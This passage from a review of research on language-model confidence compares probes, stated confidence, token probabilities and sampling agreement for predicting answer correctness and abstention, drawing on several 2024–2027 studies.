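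An early comparison that included probes strongly favoured them. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 47 billion parameters. In one test, the models judged statements, half of which the researchers had made false by changing a detail ("Victor Hugo was born in China"). The probe beat every other method by at least 0.1 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking score that here runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1, except on one Mistral model, where stated confidence did about as well. In the other test, each method predicted from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The probe again did best, and most other methods did little better than chance.

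This comparison measured only ranking, and it favoured the probe, which was trained on 54,000 labelled statements for the first test. The other methods had no training data. Mahaut and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and they expected stated confidence to catch up as models got better at following instructions.

### Forecasting: a tie in ranking, a gap in calibration

In the eight-billion-parameter forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied, stated confidence separated right from wrong forecasts about as well as the probe did. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76 on a test set of 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093 for stated confidence. The stated numbers were roughly right below 50% and too high above it. When the model stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time.

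So an overseer who releases every forecast above a fixed percentage should prefer the probe here, but one who sends the least confident tenth of forecasts to an analyst has no reason to prefer it.

Recalibrating the stated number could close much of the calibration gap between it and the probe, since the two signals rank forecasts equally well. Sarfati and colleagues fitted the probe to labelled forecasts but compared it with the stated number exactly as the model wrote it. Anyone with enough labels to train a probe also has enough to recalibrate the stated number. Probes are also not automatically well calibrated. The chosen probe was a covariance probe, which uses the way activations vary together across the text. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, ranked forecasts about as well but were persistently overconfident.

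The tie in ranking did not carry over to two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, on similar questions.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated | ECE, probe | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B forecaster | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Some of the probe's lead on the GLM models comes from a leak. The probe was supposed to read only the reasoning before the final answer, but GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer there, and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote down a probability. When the researchers removed these cases, the probe's AUROC lead was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (−0.006 to 0.111), so a ranking advantage is established only for GLM-4.5-Air. One likely reason these models differ from the forecaster is that its developers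 had trained it for this task, including stating a probability.

Both signals were less well calibrated on unfamiliar news sources, though the probe remained better than stated confidence. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.064 on sports questions and 0.140 on Al Jazeera questions, compared with 0.089 and 0.178 for stated confidence. The probe's error on Al Jazeera questions was three times its error on familiar questions. Stated confidence also lost most of its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones on the Al Jazeera questions, with an AUROC of 0.587.

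### Mathematics: what recalibration changes

Sarfati and colleagues did use some labels for the other signals in a mathematics experiment. They tested two versions of Qwen3-8B, the original and one they had trained to state calibrated confidence. They trained each probe on about 4,000 problems from a standard collection, then tested it on 580 answers to harder competition problems.

The probe separated right answers from wrong ones best in both versions, with an AUROC of 0.894 in the original and 0.929 in the specially trained version. The next best signal in both was token confidence averaged over the whole response, at 0.752 and 0.865. Stated confidence scored lower than token confidence, but these figures don't show by how much.

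The results for calibration were different. The researchers recalibrated the rival signals with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the accuracy observed around it without reversing the order of any two scores. In the original model, the probe still had a much lower ECE than stated confidence, at 0.083 against 0.270. In the specially trained model, recalibrated stated confidence was slightly better than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143. (The researchers report a difference of 0.040, with an interval that excludes zero, although these two figures differ by only 0.018.) Recalibrated stated confidence could also have a lower ECE than the probes on problems closer to the training data. The probe is therefore the better choice here for picking out answers to check, while recalibrated stated confidence is better when the overseer needs a percentage to act on.

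### Facts, logic and the value of waiting for the answer

Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared the two signals on a wider range of questions, using five open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each model stated its confidence once before answering and once after, and Kale trained probes at both points. After the answer, the best probe improved on the stated number in every domain:

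| Domain | Gain in AUROC | Reduction in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Logic | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The gains in AUROC matter more, because rescaling the stated number with a handful of labels cannot produce them. Besides the weakness already described, the gains in ECE depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in the data. Kale selected the questions so that neither kind made up more than 65% of the data, and the probes learned that mix. If a model is right 95% of the time in use, the probes' percentages would probably be too low until someone recalibrated them.

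Probes did better after the answer than before it. On factual questions, for example, average AUROC rose from 0.696 to 0.756. But waiting for the answer costs more than twice as much computing, which is wasteful if the overseer would have sent a doubtful question elsewhere anyway. Kale's remedy is to train a cheap early predictor to imitate the later probe. Let $T$ be the probe that reads the activations $h^{\text{post}}$ after the answer, trained on correctness labels. A second predictor $D$ reads only the activations $h^{\text{pre}}$ from before the answer, and training minimizes

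$$\sum_i \big(D(h_i^{\text{pre}})-T(h_i^{\text{post}})\big)^2$$

The early predictor learns from the later probe's graded estimates instead of right-or-wrong labels. That probably helps because, when the model gets a question right six times in ten, an estimate of 0.6 is less noisy than a label based on a single answer. On factual questions the early predictor reached an AUROC of 0.731, about midway between the ordinary early probe and the later probe. On logic questions it reached 0.696, compared with 0.628 for the ordinary early probe and 0.722 for the later one. Kale also reports that it beats an ordinary early probe when both train on only 25 examples, but the early predictor had an advantage because the later probe that supplied its 25 estimates had used the full set of labels.

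### A pre-registered test of sampling agreement

Only one of these comparisons, the second test by Mahaut and colleagues, included sampling agreement, which did little better than chance for most models. Ghosh and colleagues compared sampling agreement with stated confidence in an audit, fixing their hypotheses and pass marks in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems.

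Stated confidence failed the first requirement, that different ways of asking should give similar rankings. The requirement was a rank correlation of at least 0.60, but the correlation was 0.13 between the 0–100 number and the five labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to answer or skip, and −0.07 between the number and that choice. The model gave a number of 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. In about a quarter of those cases, it skipped the question when the rules allowed it, although anyone who is 90% sure gains on average by answering.

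The three signals looked almost equally well calibrated, with a pooled ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for sampling agreement. The differences are within the noise, and each figure covers a different set of questions. On the 842 questions for which all three signals were available, a clearer order appeared:

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
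| Stated confidence (five labels) | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe trained to predict disagreement among samples | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE but the worst Brier score because, after recalibration, it mostly stayed close to the models' average accuracy of 28% on these questions. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never went above 50%. Sampling agreement has twice the resolution, which more than makes up for its poorer calibration, though it costs about ten times as much to run.

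Two features of the audit limit what this result shows. Its probe is a rough approximation of the signal in the third row, computed from the prompt before the model had written anything, so an overseer can infer little from its second place about a probe trained on correctness. The resolution figures also pool models and question sets of very different difficulty. The rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83 after recalibration within each combination of model and question set, and Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to those differences in difficulty. The resolution figures for all three signals therefore partly reflect which combination a question came from. This is a bigger concern for the absolute size of the figures than for the gap between the rows.

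The audit also looked at disagreements between stated confidence and sampling agreement, using 50% as the dividing line. In the first run, stated confidence was low and agreement high on 90 questions, and the reverse was true on only 9. This imbalance is weak evidence of a tendency to undersell good answers, because in most combinations the recalibrated stated confidence could not exceed 50%, so nearly every disagreement had to go that way. Without the dividing line, the average difference between the signals was close to zero. Neither a question's length nor its dates, digits or number of named entities predicted the difference.

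An overseer would most like to know what happens when a model sounds sure but its other signals are low, as in the drug dose example. The audit has 9 such cases, all from one model on one set of mathematics problems. Using the raw reported numbers would produce many more cases, because most are 90 or above, but those cases would mainly reflect the habit of writing 90.

### Errors that every sample repeats

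Sampling agreement misses any error that a model repeats every time, and drawing more samples doesn't help. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) measured how common these errors are and whether a probe can catch them. Three models, each with eight or nine billion parameters, answered about 6,100 questions that required a calculation from a company's financial filings. Wang then drew eight more answers per question and called an answer confident if all eight matched it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

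Within that group every answer has the same agreement score, so agreement cannot rank them. Output probabilities ranked them only slightly better than chance. The best single score, chosen from several kinds of token confidence and the model's true-or-false verdict on its own answer, reached an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62, while a correctness probe reached 0.70 to 0.77. The probe's lead was largest for answers with the wrong sign and for calculation errors, where the model had found the right figures but combined them wrongly. Wang did not ask the models to state their confidence as a percentage, so the study does not compare the probe with stated confidence.

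Suppose an analyst can review 20% of all answers. With Qwen3-8B, reviewing the answers that the probe scored lowest caught 45% of the errors, compared with 37% using the true-or-false verdict and 20% choosing at random. With Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 44% for the probe and 32% for the verdict. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had almost no advantage, at 38% against 36%.

Llama's samples also varied the most. Only about a third of its answers were unanimous, and across all its answers, sampling agreement separated right from wrong better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.76. For Qwen, the probe did better, with 0.79 against 0.65 for sampling agreement. Sampling agreement works well when a model's errors vary between attempts, and poorly when the model repeats the same wrong answer. An overseer can tell which kind of model it has by checking how many of the unanimous answers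 are wrong.

The evidence is weaker on a second set of financial questions, which were shorter and easier. The probe led by between 0.06 and 0.12 among confident answers, but the set had so few confident errors that two of the three intervals include zero.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

Critics of probes argue that all of these successes may simply reflect the probe recognizing the kind of question a model gets wrong. In support of this explanation, a word-count classifier that Ghosh and colleagues ran on the questions alone matched or beat their probe's first informative layer in 9 of 11 factual settings.

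The objection is weaker at the probe's best layer, where the probe scored higher than the word counts in all 11 settings, by 0.04 to 0.13 in AUROC. This is weak evidence, because picking the best of 21 depths on about a hundred questions inflates the margin. Still, the word-count result is about early layers and shouldn't be generalized to all of them. It also applies mostly to factual recall. On grade-school mathematics, the word counts scored between 0.50 and 0.63, and the probe beat them in all four models tested, though only narrowly in one.

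Wang used a stricter control, a probe trained on the activations of a model with random weights. This probe still reached an AUROC of 0.625 on the financial questions, because even random activations preserve some surface features of the text. An AUROC of 0.70 from a probe on a trained model is therefore much less impressive than it looks when compared with chance, which is 0.5.

Other studies confirm that much of a probe's ability to rank answers is present before the model answers. In Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster, a probe that read only the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76, no lower than the chosen probe's. Among the confident answers in Wang's study, a prompt-only probe reached 0.70 to 0.73, and reading the answer added at most 0.04. A prompt-only probe gives every answer to the same question the same score, so it can flag questions the model is likely to get wrong but can't tell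 which answers to a given question are right.

How much this matters depends on the overseer's task. Recognizing hard questions is useful when each question gets one answer and the overseer has to decide which answers to check. A pharmacist, for example, would rather check the difficult doses than a random sample. But it doesn't help the overseer choose among several answers to the same question. A probe that relies on recognizing hard questions is also more likely to fail when the questions change, because it has learned which topics are hard for the model but little about topics outside its training data.

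Kirin tried to separate the two explanations using a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token. On a first set of logic puzzles, a probe that read the first 48 tokens of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. To account for question difficulty, the comparison on a second, larger set combined token confidence with six facts about the puzzle. That combination scored 0.681, and the probe scored 0.683. Combining all of these gave 0.734, but the interval for the gain from adding the activations was −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero. The comparison slightly disadvantages the probe, because one of the six facts was which option was correct, which an overseer would not know.

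The probe distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token confidence and the puzzle facts. Difficulty can't explain this result, but timing might. In most pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. Across all the pairs, the probe picked the right answer 76% of the time when the wrong one concluded sooner and 52% of the time otherwise. It may have been detecting early conclusions more than errors.

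Detecting this did not require activations. A word-count classifier that read the same 48 tokens of reasoning did as well as the probe on the held-out pairs, at 75%. An overseer who can see a model's reasoning but not its activations could first try training a text classifier on that reasoning. The result has also been hard to replicate. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs on grade-school mathematics and in 57% on a sister model, and both intervals include 50%. Kirin fairly calls these tests unresolved, since the models produced too few mixed sets of right and wrong answers to settle the matter.

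### How much the output probabilities already contain

Another reason to doubt probes is that even if they read something real, the token probabilities may contain it too. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a very small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, which seems to be a striking case of hidden knowledge.

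The difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" had an AUROC of 0.89. The logits favored "YES" in every case, so the written answer never changed, but the margin was larger when the conclusion was valid. Raising the logit difference required for a "YES" increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without using activations. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits nearly disappeared (0.989 against 0.980). When the models wrote free text instead, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat probes on new data.

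For a yes-or-no question, an overseer with access to token probabilities may gain almost nothing by training a probe. *Not One Belief* reports the same pattern. On a model's first answers, token confidence, a probe and the model's true-or-false verdict all had AUROCs near 0.85, while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564. In that case, much of the information about correctness in the token probabilities was missing from the stated confidence.

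The probe did better on longer answers. On Wang's financial questions, it scored 0.79 for Qwen over all answers, against 0.69 for the true-or-false verdict. In the mathematics experiment, it beat token confidence by 0.06 in one model and 0.14 in the other, probably because averaging over hundreds of tokens of working obscures the few that decide the answer. Whatever the answer length, an overseer should adopt a probe only if it outperforms the token probabilities, the visible text and the question's difficulty, not just chance.

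### Moving a probe to new topics

Probes are least reliable when the subject changes. When Wang trained a probe on one of two sets of financial questions and tested it on the other, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the model's own output probabilities on the new set. This happened even though the sets are similar, as both ask for numbers from company reports. Mahaut and colleagues' probe lost 0.15 to 0.31 in ranking score between two collections of facts, though it stayed above chance.

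How much accuracy a probe loses on a new dataset depends heavily on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same transfer test on three models, with probes trained on one of three datasets and tested on the other two. The Llama probes kept 81% of their lead over always guessing the more common outcome, while the Gemma and Qwen probes did worse on average than that guess. The Gemma probes had looked better than the Qwen probes on their original datasets, so a good score there was a poor guide to which probes would work on new ones.

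Probes tend to transfer better within a domain than across domains. Kale's early predictors worked on new sets of factual questions after training on others, but did much worse when moved from facts to mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues' mathematics probes worked on harder problems than those they were trained on. Stated confidence avoids the transfer problem because it needs no training data, but its collapse on the Al Jazeera questions shows that it can also fail on unfamiliar material. In the drug-dose case, the overseer should give weight to the probe's 40% if the probe has been right about other doses. If it has only been used on trivia questions, the overseer should first label some medical answers and test it on those.

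### Stated confidence in frontier models

For the strongest proprietary models, an outside overseer usually has only the stated confidence, and public tests cover only that. In the broadest test, reported in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 1,500 multiple-choice questions to 33 models in March and April 2026. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.498, about chance, for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 0.649. The best of these figures are in the same range as those for probes on open-weight models, but the questions differ, so we can't conclude that frontier models' stated confidence now separates right answers from wrong ones as well as probes do.

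A model's size and general ability did not reliably predict how well its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. OpenAI's two open-weight models scored about 0.80, well above GPT-5.4. An earlier version of the analysis gave one of them 0.530 because the software recorded its confidence as 50 whenever it could not find a number in the reply, which happened 980 times. Averaged over all models, stated confidence separated right and wrong answers best on applied and professional questions (0.750) and worst on formal reasoning and natural science (about 0.66). Cacioli warns that a single model's pattern of scores across subjects is too noisy to rely on.

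These models discriminate between right and wrong answers better than they calibrate their confidence. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) classes five models as discriminating but miscalibrated, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the exception in that group. The threshold for discrimination was an AUROC of only 0.60. In Kale's tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, confidence before answering had an AUROC of 0.61 on facts and on mathematics and 0.73 on logic. Asking for confidence again after the answer generally helped, most of all in mathematics.

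The medical evidence that could help with the drug dose is very thin. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5, 0.873 for the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano and 0.786 for GPT-4.1 mini. Each model answered 108 scored questions, and these three each made four to six errors, so one unusual error could change their order.

Cacioli's results also show why an overseer has to test the exact format it will use. Twenty of the 33 models had taken another test, in which they could keep or withdraw each answer instead of giving a percentage. Their performance on that test was uncorrelated with how well their percentages worked on the multiple-choice questions (rank correlation 0.00).

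A rising AUROC can mislead because a model's score can improve while it is still highly confident in some wrong answers. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, AUROC rose from 0.708 to 0.798, and average stated confidence fell from 89% to 81% on the questions that the older model had got wrong with high confidence and the newer one still got wrong. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.771, but mainly because the newer model corrected 83% of the older model's high-confidence errors. On the 32 questions that it newly got wrong, its average stated confidence was 91%.

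## What the stated number reports, if not the chance of being right

When a model states an average confidence of 91% in its wrong answers, it may be estimating its accuracy badly, or the number may reflect something other than accuracy. An overseer would need to recalibrate or replace a bad estimate of accuracy, but might keep a good indicator of something else for another use.

The model may have a single internal confidence, of which the stated number is a noisy copy. This is close to the "lossy channel" that Zhang and colleagues describe. Alternatively, the stated number may reflect a separate judgement about the finished answer, closer to the model's willingness to commit to it.

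If the stated number is a noisy copy of the internal confidence, it should predict everything the internal confidence predicts, but less well, and changing the internal confidence should change the number. If it is a separate judgement, it could predict correctness poorly and the model's behaviour well, and an experimenter should be able to change one signal without changing the other. Showing that the two signals together predict better than either alone isn't enough to establish that they are separate, because two noisy measurements of the same quantity would also predict better together.

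### Four phases of an abstention experiment

The abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues is the most direct test. It has four phases and covers GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

In the first phase, the researchers recorded the models' token confidence and stated confidence on four-option factual questions. The models did not yet have the option to abstain, so it could not influence either signal.

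The second phase added the option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its token confidence from the first phase predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty and wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text did. At a token confidence of 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

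Stated confidence and token confidence were only moderately correlated, and they differed in what they predicted. The last two columns show how much each signal improves a prediction of abstention based on the question alone. Pseudo-R² measures this improvement and is roughly comparable to a share of variance explained.

| Model | Correlation of the two signals | AUROC for correctness, stated | AUROC for correctness, token | Gain for abstention, stated | Gain for abstention, token |
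|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.37 | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.091 | 0.059 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.41 | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.113 | 0.157 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.43 | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.070 | 0.066 |

In three of the four models, stated confidence was close to chance at separating right from wrong answers, but it predicted abstention about as well as token confidence did. Adding it to token confidence still improved the prediction after recalibration had removed most of the calibration error in the stated numbers.

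These figures count against the simplest version of the noisy-copy explanation. Suppose there is one internal confidence $C$, and that stated confidence $s$ and token confidence $t$ are both copies of it with independent noise. For any outcome $y$ that is related to the two signals only through $C$,

$$\frac{\text{corr}(s,y)}{\text{corr}(t,y)}=\frac{\text{corr}(s,C)}{\text{corr}(t,C)}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the outcome. So if stated confidence is a much noisier copy of token confidence, it should be much worse at predicting both correctness and abstention. In GPT-4o it is much worse at predicting correctness but equally good at predicting abstention. The comparison is rough because the table doesn't give correlations with the outcomes, but the mismatch is large and appears in all four models. Stated confidence must therefore carry some information about abstention that has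 little to do with correctness.

The third phase tested whether changing Gemma's internal confidence changes how often it abstains. It used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers (a steering vector) to the model's activations while it runs. To build the vector, Kumaran and colleagues chose 25 correct answers for which Gemma's probability for its best option was far above its probability for abstaining, and 25 for which the margin was small. They then subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. At full strength, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

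This large swing shows that the steered quantity affects abstention, but it is weaker evidence about confidence in being right. The researchers selected the examples partly by the probability of abstaining, so the vector partly encodes the choice it was used to change. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability shifting from the abstain option to the real answers. But Gemma always picks the most probable option, so this shift is almost the same as abstaining less. The experiment also doesn't show whether stated confidence has any causal role, because the researchers built the vector from token probabilities.

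In the fourth phase, the models had to rate their confidence silently and answer only if it exceeded a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it literally. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

$$T_{50}=1.80\,c-97.6$$

where $c$ is its token confidence in percent. At 80% token confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o abstained half the time even when its confidence was far above the threshold. The weight on confidence was 1.80 for GPT-4o but only 0.66 for Gemma. Gemma also hardly abstained at all under the original wording, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one under which it always abstained at a threshold of 100%. An overseer who tells a model to answer only when it is 90% sure can't assume that the answers it gives will meet that standard.

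### One internal state, more than one quantity

Kumaran and colleagues also looked for a common source of the two signals. They predicted both from Gemma's activations at the colon after "Answer", just before it chose an option. The activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token confidence. Once the researchers accounted for the activations, neither signal helped to predict the other. They conclude that each signal reflects only part of a richer internal state.

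As expected, token confidence can be predicted at this position, because the model computes its answer probabilities from these activations. The result for stated confidence is more informative, since the model produced that number later, in a separate pass. Both signals can be predicted from the same activations, but this doesn't mean they reflect a single confidence. Most of what the activations revealed about each signal was specific to that signal (27 of the 39 percentage points for stated confidence, and 45 of the 58 for token confidence).

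The richer state also contained little hidden information about which answers were right. A probe on it predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly worse than token confidence did. The activations were much better at predicting which questions Gemma would later decline, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers accounted for both confidence signals, and although the abstain option had not yet appeared. Difficulty and wording explained almost none of this. The researchers don't know what the activations encode, but it behaves more like a readiness to answer than an estimate of accuracy.

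### When the model forms the number

A model could work out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or it could form a judgement along with the answer and look it up later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then the request for a confidence. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at the line break can reflect the question and the answer but not the request. Any confidence found there must have formed before the request.

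Steering at the line break moved the stated confidence up or down, most strongly around layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the model states its confidence, worked best around layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. This suggests that the model stores a judgement at the line break and retrieves it when stating its confidence.

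The activations at the line break might still represent the content of the answer rather than confidence in it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues copied these activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, and the model then stated lower confidence on the second question. Copying in the other direction raised stated confidence. Both changes were larger than those caused by copying activations between questions of similar confidence.

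Kumaran and colleagues then blocked paths that carry information to the final token. In a short prompt, preventing the final token from reading the line break changed about 21% of the reports. Preventing it from reading the question and answer directly changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The model therefore mostly does not compute the number afresh when asked for it. But most reports did not change when the line break was blocked, and in a longer prompt blocking it had no effect, perhaps because the information took other routes through the many tokens in between. The researchers therefore treat the stored judgement as the main source of the number but not the only one.

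The model seems to form its confidence judgement as it finishes the answer. Steering at the last token of the answer changed stated confidence, but steering at the first token and intervening at the colon before the answer did not. The model computes the probabilities of the first answer token at that colon, so changes there should have moved the stated number if it were a copy of the signal that selects the answer. In the abstention study, however, steering Gemma at the corresponding position greatly changed how often it abstained.

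Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in the stated number, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The 10% probably understates the relationship, because the token probabilities of a free-text answer also depend on its wording. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the stated number being mainly a copy of token confidence.

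Even as a separate judgement, stated confidence can still predict correctness. On these trivia questions, its AUROC for correctness was 0.71, against 0.75 for token confidence, a much smaller gap than in the abstention study. The line break played a similar role in mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. In Magistral, the written reasoning also carried information about confidence, so disrupting the line break alone had little effect.

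### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, approached the question geometrically. A linear probe reads activations along a direction, given by its list of weights. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. They then compared the two directions using the cosine of the angle between them:

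$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the directions $u$ and $v$ are the same, −1 means they are opposite, and 0 means they are orthogonal (at right angles).

In a hypothetical model with only two activation values, $x$ and $y$, the accuracy probe reads $x$, so its direction is $(1,0)$, and stated confidence follows $y$, so its direction is $(0,1)$. The cosine between the two directions is 0. The drug-dose answer is at $(0.40, 0.95)$, so the probe gives 40% and the model states 95%. Reducing $y$ to 0.40 lowers the stated confidence to 40% without changing the probe's estimate.

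Two signals can still be correlated when their directions are orthogonal. If every question in this toy model lay on the diagonal, at points such as $(0.2, 0.2)$ and $(0.9, 0.9)$, the two readings would always agree. Orthogonality only means that one signal can change without the other, which may never happen in practice.

In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer, which is about what chance would give. In a space of 3,600 dimensions, for example, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of around 0.017. The result therefore shows that the probes are not aligned, but not that the model has a special arrangement for keeping the signals apart.

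Comparing only two directions could miss shared structure, so Miao and Ungar also tested ten directions for each signal. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the stated-confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, and removing the ten stated-confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The best-correlated combinations of the two sets had correlations across questions mostly between 0.23 and 0.36, and never above 0.40. The two signals are weakly related in this model, much as stated and token confidence were in the abstention study.

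They conclude that the activations contain the information needed for an accurate report but that the model fails to use it. The accuracy probe supports the first claim for mathematics, where it explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on new questions. But this probe read only the question, so it may mostly have recognized hard problems. On the factual questions of the abstention study, Gemma's activations revealed much less about correctness, so how much the model fails to report depends on the task.

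### Does reasoning spoil the report?

Miao and Ungar also report that asking a model to solve a problem and rate its confidence together makes the rating worse, which they call the "reasoning contamination effect". They compared a prompt that asked only for a rating with one that asked for both. Here they defined each direction as the difference between average activations, for example between questions with high and low stated confidence. With the rating-only prompt, the cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions reached 0.26, so the two were not orthogonal by this method. With the joint prompt, it fell as low as −0.63.

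The experiment does not fully support the name. The joint prompt told the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem, and the researchers read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Reasoning that had not yet happened could not have contaminated those activations, although the instruction to solve the problem could have changed how the model prepared its reply. The evidence also concerns directions, not how well calibrated the ratings were under the two prompts. One result does favour separating the tasks, because the model's answers became less accurate when the researchers steered its stated confidence during a joint reply. An overseer can easily test both formats, and should also test a rating given after the solution, which this experiment did not cover.

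### Steering the report towards the probe

If stated confidence has its own direction, pushing activations along it should change the number. Miao and Ungar built steering vectors by asking for a rating under eleven instructions, which ranged from warning the model that it was probably wrong to encouraging it to trust its reasoning. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering could lower average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 18% or raise it to 86%. A vector built from mathematics also changed stated confidence on general knowledge questions, though only slightly in Qwen. Because the vectors come from instructions to sound more or less sure, they may capture a confident or cautious manner as much as any assessment of the problem.

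Vectors from base models also worked in the instruction-tuned versions of the same models:

| Instruction-tuned model | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.6% | 63.2% | 90.2% |

The transfer test shows that the direction for stated confidence survives instruction tuning and can still control the stated number. Miao and Ungar suggest that tuned models are overconfident because they fail to read out a signal they still have, but the test can't establish this because it didn't check whether the accuracy direction also survived.

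In their last experiment, the researchers used the accuracy probe to adjust the model's stated confidence. They took the probe's estimate of the chance of a right answer to each question and recalibrated it using separate questions. They then looked up how much steering would, on average, make the model state that number, and applied it while the model stated its confidence. ECE on mathematics fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in the Llama base model, from 0.351 to 0.033 in the Mistral base model and from 0.360 to 0.107 in the Qwen base model.

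These are large improvements, but the comparison favours steering because the unsteered numbers were not recalibrated. The scores also compare the average of 50 stated confidences with the accuracy of 50 attempts, so a single report would be noisier. More importantly, the steered number is the probe's estimate stated by the model, so an overseer with access to the probe could read the 40% for the drug dose directly. Steering helps mainly when the number has to reach a user who sees only the text, and a developer could also do this by training the model's stated confidence to match a probe.

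### A general push towards high numbers

Neither explanation accounts for how high the numbers usually are. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high stated confidence in wrong answers. They studied two instruction-tuned models with about three billion parameters each. The models answered a question, then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the bias towards high ratings by subtracting the average logit of six low ratings from the average logit of six high ones.

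They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the correct one and traced which internal connections changed this measure. They used only cases where the correct answer sharply lowered it, meaning that the model leaned more towards high ratings for its wrong answer than for the correct one. Less than 0.6% of the connections, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the effect. Disabling them reduced the lean towards high ratings by 74% to 79%. At least eight of the ten most important components were the same across different question sets. Further substitution tests suggested that these components respond to the answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is right.

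The late components' effect on the stated number looks more like a built-in habit than a copied confidence or a considered judgement. It is compatible with the evidence for a stored judgement if that judgement makes the number vary from answer to answer while the late components raise its general level. Nobody has tested this combination directly, but it would explain why stated confidence can contain some information about an answer and still be near 95% most of the time.

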